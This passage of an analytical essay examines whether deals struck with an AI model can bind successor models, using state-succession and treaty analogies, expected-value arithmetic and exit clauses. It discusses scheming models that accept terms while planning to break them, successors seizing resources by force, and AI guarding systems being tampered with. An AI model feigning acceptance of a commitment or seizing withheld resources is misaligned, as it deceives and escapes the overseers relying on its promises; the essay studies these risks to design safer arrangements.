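It is also hard to predict what training will pass on. In some experiments, Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents written to give them a preference. When the documents expressed the preference in the first person, the teacher's own preference was stronger, but less of it passed to the student. Model A's apparent commitment to a deal might similarly be a poor guide to how committed Model B will be. Redwood Research adds that later models, after training on news coverage of earlier deals, might offer deals they cannot keep.

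### Adoption by each new model

The developer could instead ask each new model to adopt the deal expressly, much as a new state sends a notification of succession. Before giving Model B control of anything, the developer would show it the terms and what Model A had received, and record whether Model B accepted. The developer should also record whether people had released any part of the promise. In Wei and colleagues' study, models stopped carrying out cancelled promises when told whether the promise still stood, but not when told only whom it was made to.

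If Model B adopts the commitment, it becomes the debtor in its own name. The banks that held Soviet-era loans valued such a change in 2000, but they had already seen Russia treat its own bonds better than its inherited debts. Nobody has shown that AI models treat their own commitments better than inherited ones, and Model B's acceptance would mean little if the developer had trained it to accept.

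A refusal would be more informative. The developer would learn of the problem in time to keep Model A in service, whereas creditors cannot keep an old government in office just because the next one refuses to pay. Asking Model B would identify an honest model that disliked the terms, but not a scheming one that accepted them and planned to break them later.

Every later model would have to adopt the promise again. If each replacement has a 90% chance of producing a model that keeps it, and one failure loses everything, a promise of 100 units has an expected value of 90 after one replacement and about 73 after three. If a later model came from another developer, that developer would also have to agree to ask the model to adopt the promise.

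### Assets and several successors

Assets can partly substitute for legal continuity without settling who is the same party. A foundation like the one Redwood Research proposes could hold computing time for whichever model controls the 100 units, and release some each year that the model leaves the units alone. It would not matter whether that model was Model A's descendant or a rival's product. The arrangement would fail if the model no longer needed the computing time or could take it by force.

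Forethought considers a stronger way for rival states to enforce an agreement, in which they jointly build an AI-controlled force that would deter either side from breaking it. In the past, control of such a force would have been the most valuable thing either side could seize, but Forethought hopes that designing the AI systems jointly could make them hard to tamper with. This is less likely to work if Model B is far more capable than the systems guarding the agreement.

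Several models might also replace Model A at once. They could divide a monetary debt, as Yugoslavia's successors eventually did. If one model received 70% of Model A's computing time and another received 30%, they could owe 70 and 30 units. They cannot divide a promise to leave something alone, because a single model that breaks it might take all 100 units.

Suppose ten successors each have a 95% chance of keeping the promise. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60%. If they are copies of a single model, they will probably all keep it or all break it, so the chance is closer to 95%. A varied group of successors is therefore less likely to keep this kind of promise, although Assadi's argument for property rights depends on the successors being varied.

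### Clauses that allow a way out

A deal could include clauses that apply if Model B judges Model A's promise to be foolish. Forethought examines such clauses for agreements that states or people might make before AI transforms the economy. The parties in its examples are assumed to last, so extending the examples to Models A and B is an inference.

Some agreements have to be made early because they depend on neither side knowing who will win. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. One of them will eventually control 10,000 and the other only 1, and each has an even chance of winning. If both value every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a certain 100 units. Both would therefore prefer an agreement to share equally, which would give each about 5,000, but once one side knows it will win, it has no reason to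 share.

People and AI might benefit from making a similar agreement while neither knows which will be stronger, because it would insure each against ending up weaker. But Model A gains from this insurance only if it cares what its successors end up with.

Forethought's ways of limiting the risk of a bad agreement include the following.

- The agreement could cover a fixed period, such as 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a party that has become stronger will demand better terms, and people might be weaker at every review.
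- The parties could let an agreed future AI cancel the deal if it was unwise given what they could have known at the time. The judge would have to distinguish a real mistake from later regret. Model B would always have a reason to claim a mistake, so it should not choose the judge.
- A cap could limit how much anyone may stake, for instance to 10% of what they may eventually own. A cap would also weaken Model B's complaint that a less capable predecessor had given away its future.

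An exit clause weakens the terms of a promise, but it could still benefit the party that received the promise. Suppose a promise is worth 100 units if kept, and Model B has a 50% chance of keeping it without an exit clause. Its expected value is 50 units. Now suppose an exit clause lets an independent judge cancel the deal. There is a 20% chance that the judge cancels it, but Model B has a 70% chance of keeping a deal that survives, because it accepts that the terms were fair. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 units.
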